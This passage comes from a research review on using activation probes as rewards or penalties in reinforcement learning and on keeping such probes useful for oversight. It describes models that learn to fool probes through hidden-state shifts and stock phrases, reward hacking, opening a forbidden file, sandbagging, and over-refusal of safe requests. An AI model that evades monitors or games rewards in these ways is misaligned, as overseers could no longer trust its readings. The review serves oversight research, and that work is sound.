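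An AUROC of 0.98 gave no protection, because it was measured on responses the model wrote before training changed how it responds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar result for monitors that penalize reward hacking. Artificial monitors that made random errors on 10% or 30% of responses worked at least as well in training as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a real probe's mistakes because they follow a pattern, which random errors lack.

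Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the baseline as safe by construction. The derivation supports this, but they had only written the code for the comparison, not run it. The two limited uses avoided the collapse, though their gains in accuracy were not statistically significant when the researchers counted one response per problem. Neither use fully removes the pressure on the reading. With multiplication, a right answer with a reading of 0.9 earns more than one with 0.6, and a wrong answer can still earn up to 0.1. Selection cut the average number of answers per response from 1.83 to 0.91, which the researchers describe as committing early. Because the average fell below one, at least 9% of the responses contained no answer.

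The researchers recommend the baseline and the two limited uses especially for tasks without an automatic checker. But all three need a checker to supply the reward. On a task that nobody can grade, the probe would have to supply the reward, and that use failed.

The project also tested whether steering along the probe's direction changed the model's accuracy. Before training used the probe as the reward, accuracy was within 7 points of that with a random direction, and not consistently higher or lower. After that training, accuracy was 8 points higher than with a random direction at one of three steering strengths. Steering along a different direction that also predicted correctness, but that training hadn't optimized, had no such effect.

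Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimizing the direction gave it a causal role. That would matter to an overseer, because training on a reading could then change what the reading does inside the model as well as how well it predicts. The evidence is thin, though. At that strength, steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%, and most of the 8-point difference between the two directions arose because the random one lowered accuracy to 17.0%. At twice the strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one. The researchers repeated the reading experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but not the training on the probe or the steering that followed.

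### Where internal rewards have worked

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a similar method made Gemma 3 12B state fewer falsehoods in long factual answers. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each claim. Another pair of probes scores any retraction or correction, and that score is part of the reward. The researchers trained the probes on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

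The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from its retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting these into the answer, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced about 31% fewer false claims, so training accounts for only part of the improvement. The trained model made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce false claims simply by making fewer claims. Gemini graded both the results and the probes' training data, so the evaluation could share some of the probes' errors, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

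Several design choices could explain why this reward worked and the one in the Countdown project didn't. Goodfire's probes read each response through a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its score only by writing something different. Yeung and Ramaswamy also used a separate copy, but they reloaded it from the latest version of the model each round, so changes in the model's hidden states could affect the score too.

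The Goodfire reward also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and substance, and a constraint kept corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40, so the model couldn't rely on the easier of the two. Its probes were trained for a narrower task, detecting whether a single claim had been fixed, using examples of both good and bad attempts. The Countdown probe had no comparable training set of well-phrased wrong answers. Model size could also matter. The difference can't be due to a shorter Goodfire run, because that run lasted 360 steps and the Countdown reward was already failing by step 40. No experiment has tested these differences between the two set-ups one at a time.

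*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, tested some of them separately. In its version of Countdown, Qwen3.5-9B could find the target in a file it was instructed not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%. In another setup, the researchers kept the ordinary reward for solving the problem, as in the limited uses from the student project, but subtracted a reading for forbidden actions. The model then almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of problems honestly.

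A second experiment removed that support and used a reading for harmful content as the whole reward, with a separate penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. With a frozen copy of the model as the reader, the harmfulness score of Mistral 7B's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.01. But these models also refused 14–20% of safe requests that resembled harmful ones. With longer training, answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores. A frozen copy therefore prevents a model from raising its reward through its hidden states, but the model can still write text that exploits the reader's mistakes.

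### What an overseer loses

Models trained against an activation monitor can learn to satisfy it without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this with probes that stayed fixed during training. An overseer mainly loses independent evidence. In the Countdown project, a reading of 0.99 would have been a good reason to trust an answer before the model was trained on the estimate. After that training, the model's readings averaged 0.99 even though it was wrong two times out of three.

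The same would happen to the comparisons that could expose reward hacking or sandbagging. For example, a developer might penalize any response whose estimated reward is much higher than its estimated correctness. Training could then shrink the gap by reducing the hacking, or by changing the two readings without reducing it. The developer could no longer tell from a small gap which had happened.

How much a probe deteriorates depends on how training uses it. A reward changes which responses the model tends to write. If training also passes gradients through the probe, it directly changes the hidden states that the model computes for the same text. In Fel and colleagues' experiment with the forbidden file, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates with gradients through the probe, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 without them.

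Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty can be enough to shift a model's hidden states away from what a probe detects. In some runs this happened even though the penalty had suppressed the hacking, so good behaviour doesn't show that the monitor still works. When they dropped the flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them, the hidden states didn't shift this way, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

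Some critics call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Nanda replies in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that refusing to study it would be a mistake, though he doesn't know whether using it on the most advanced models would do more good than harm. The results above support studying the technique, but they are also a reason for developers to keep at least one probe out of training.

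### Checking with a held-out probe

A held-out probe should be kept out of the reward, and developers should also not use its readings to filter training data, adjust settings or choose between finished models. Those uses also select for high readings, though more slowly than including them in the reward does.

Suppose a developer fits two correctness probes, A and B, on separate sets of graded responses. The model solves 60% of a set of problems, and both probes average 0.60 on them. The developer then rewards the model according to A and does not use B in training. Afterward, A averages 0.95, B averages 0.70, and the model solves 62% of a graded sample. The model has barely improved, and the gap between the probes would have raised suspicion even without the graded sample.

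But two probes fitted to similar data may share the same mistakes, so B would rise along with A. Reading from another layer may not help either. When Fel and colleagues passed gradients through a harmfulness probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. It is safer to fit B to a different kind of data, such as wrong answers rewritten in the style of right ones, and still grade a sample of the trained model's work.

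The developer should test a held-out probe on two sets of responses. Running old responses through the trained model shows whether its hidden states have changed, because the text is the same. New responses written by the trained model show whether it now writes text that misleads the probe. In the Countdown project, testing only the old responses could have missed the problem, since the stock phrases appeared in the new ones.

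If the old probe has failed, fitting a new one shows whether the information is still there. After the forbidden-file experiment, new linear probes reached 0.97–0.98, even where the original had fallen to 0.57. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports similar recoveries for harmfulness and dishonesty, after training in which the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed. But a new probe needs labels the overseer can trust, and the overseer can't get those from the test results of a model that may be sandbagging.

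### Why ordinary training also makes probes stale

A probe can stop working even if nobody trains on it, because any later training may change the hidden states. Preference training, for example, shifted readings on the value axis.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how common this is by fitting probes for four properties, such as harmful requests and personal information, to two small models and testing the same probes after routine updates. When the weights were stored at lower precision, only about 2% of cases lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. After fine-tuning, 43–54% of cases lost that much, and in about 14% the AUROC fell below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, as did realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, which needs no labels.

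None of Duan's probes measured expected success, and a correctness probe may stay accurate for longer. In the Countdown project, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning still had an AUROC of 0.95 after 100 training steps, compared with 0.98 for a newly fitted probe. That was a short run on a single task, so a developer should still recheck a success probe after every round of training.

A developer can separate ordinary staleness from the effect of training on the probe's reading by training a second copy of the model in the same way but without the probe. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, the original probe's AUROC was 0.87 on such a control model, 0.84–0.86 when the probe's reading served as a reward, and 0.58–0.64 when gradients passed through the probe. Nearly all of the drop to 0.58–0.64 therefore came from training through the probe.
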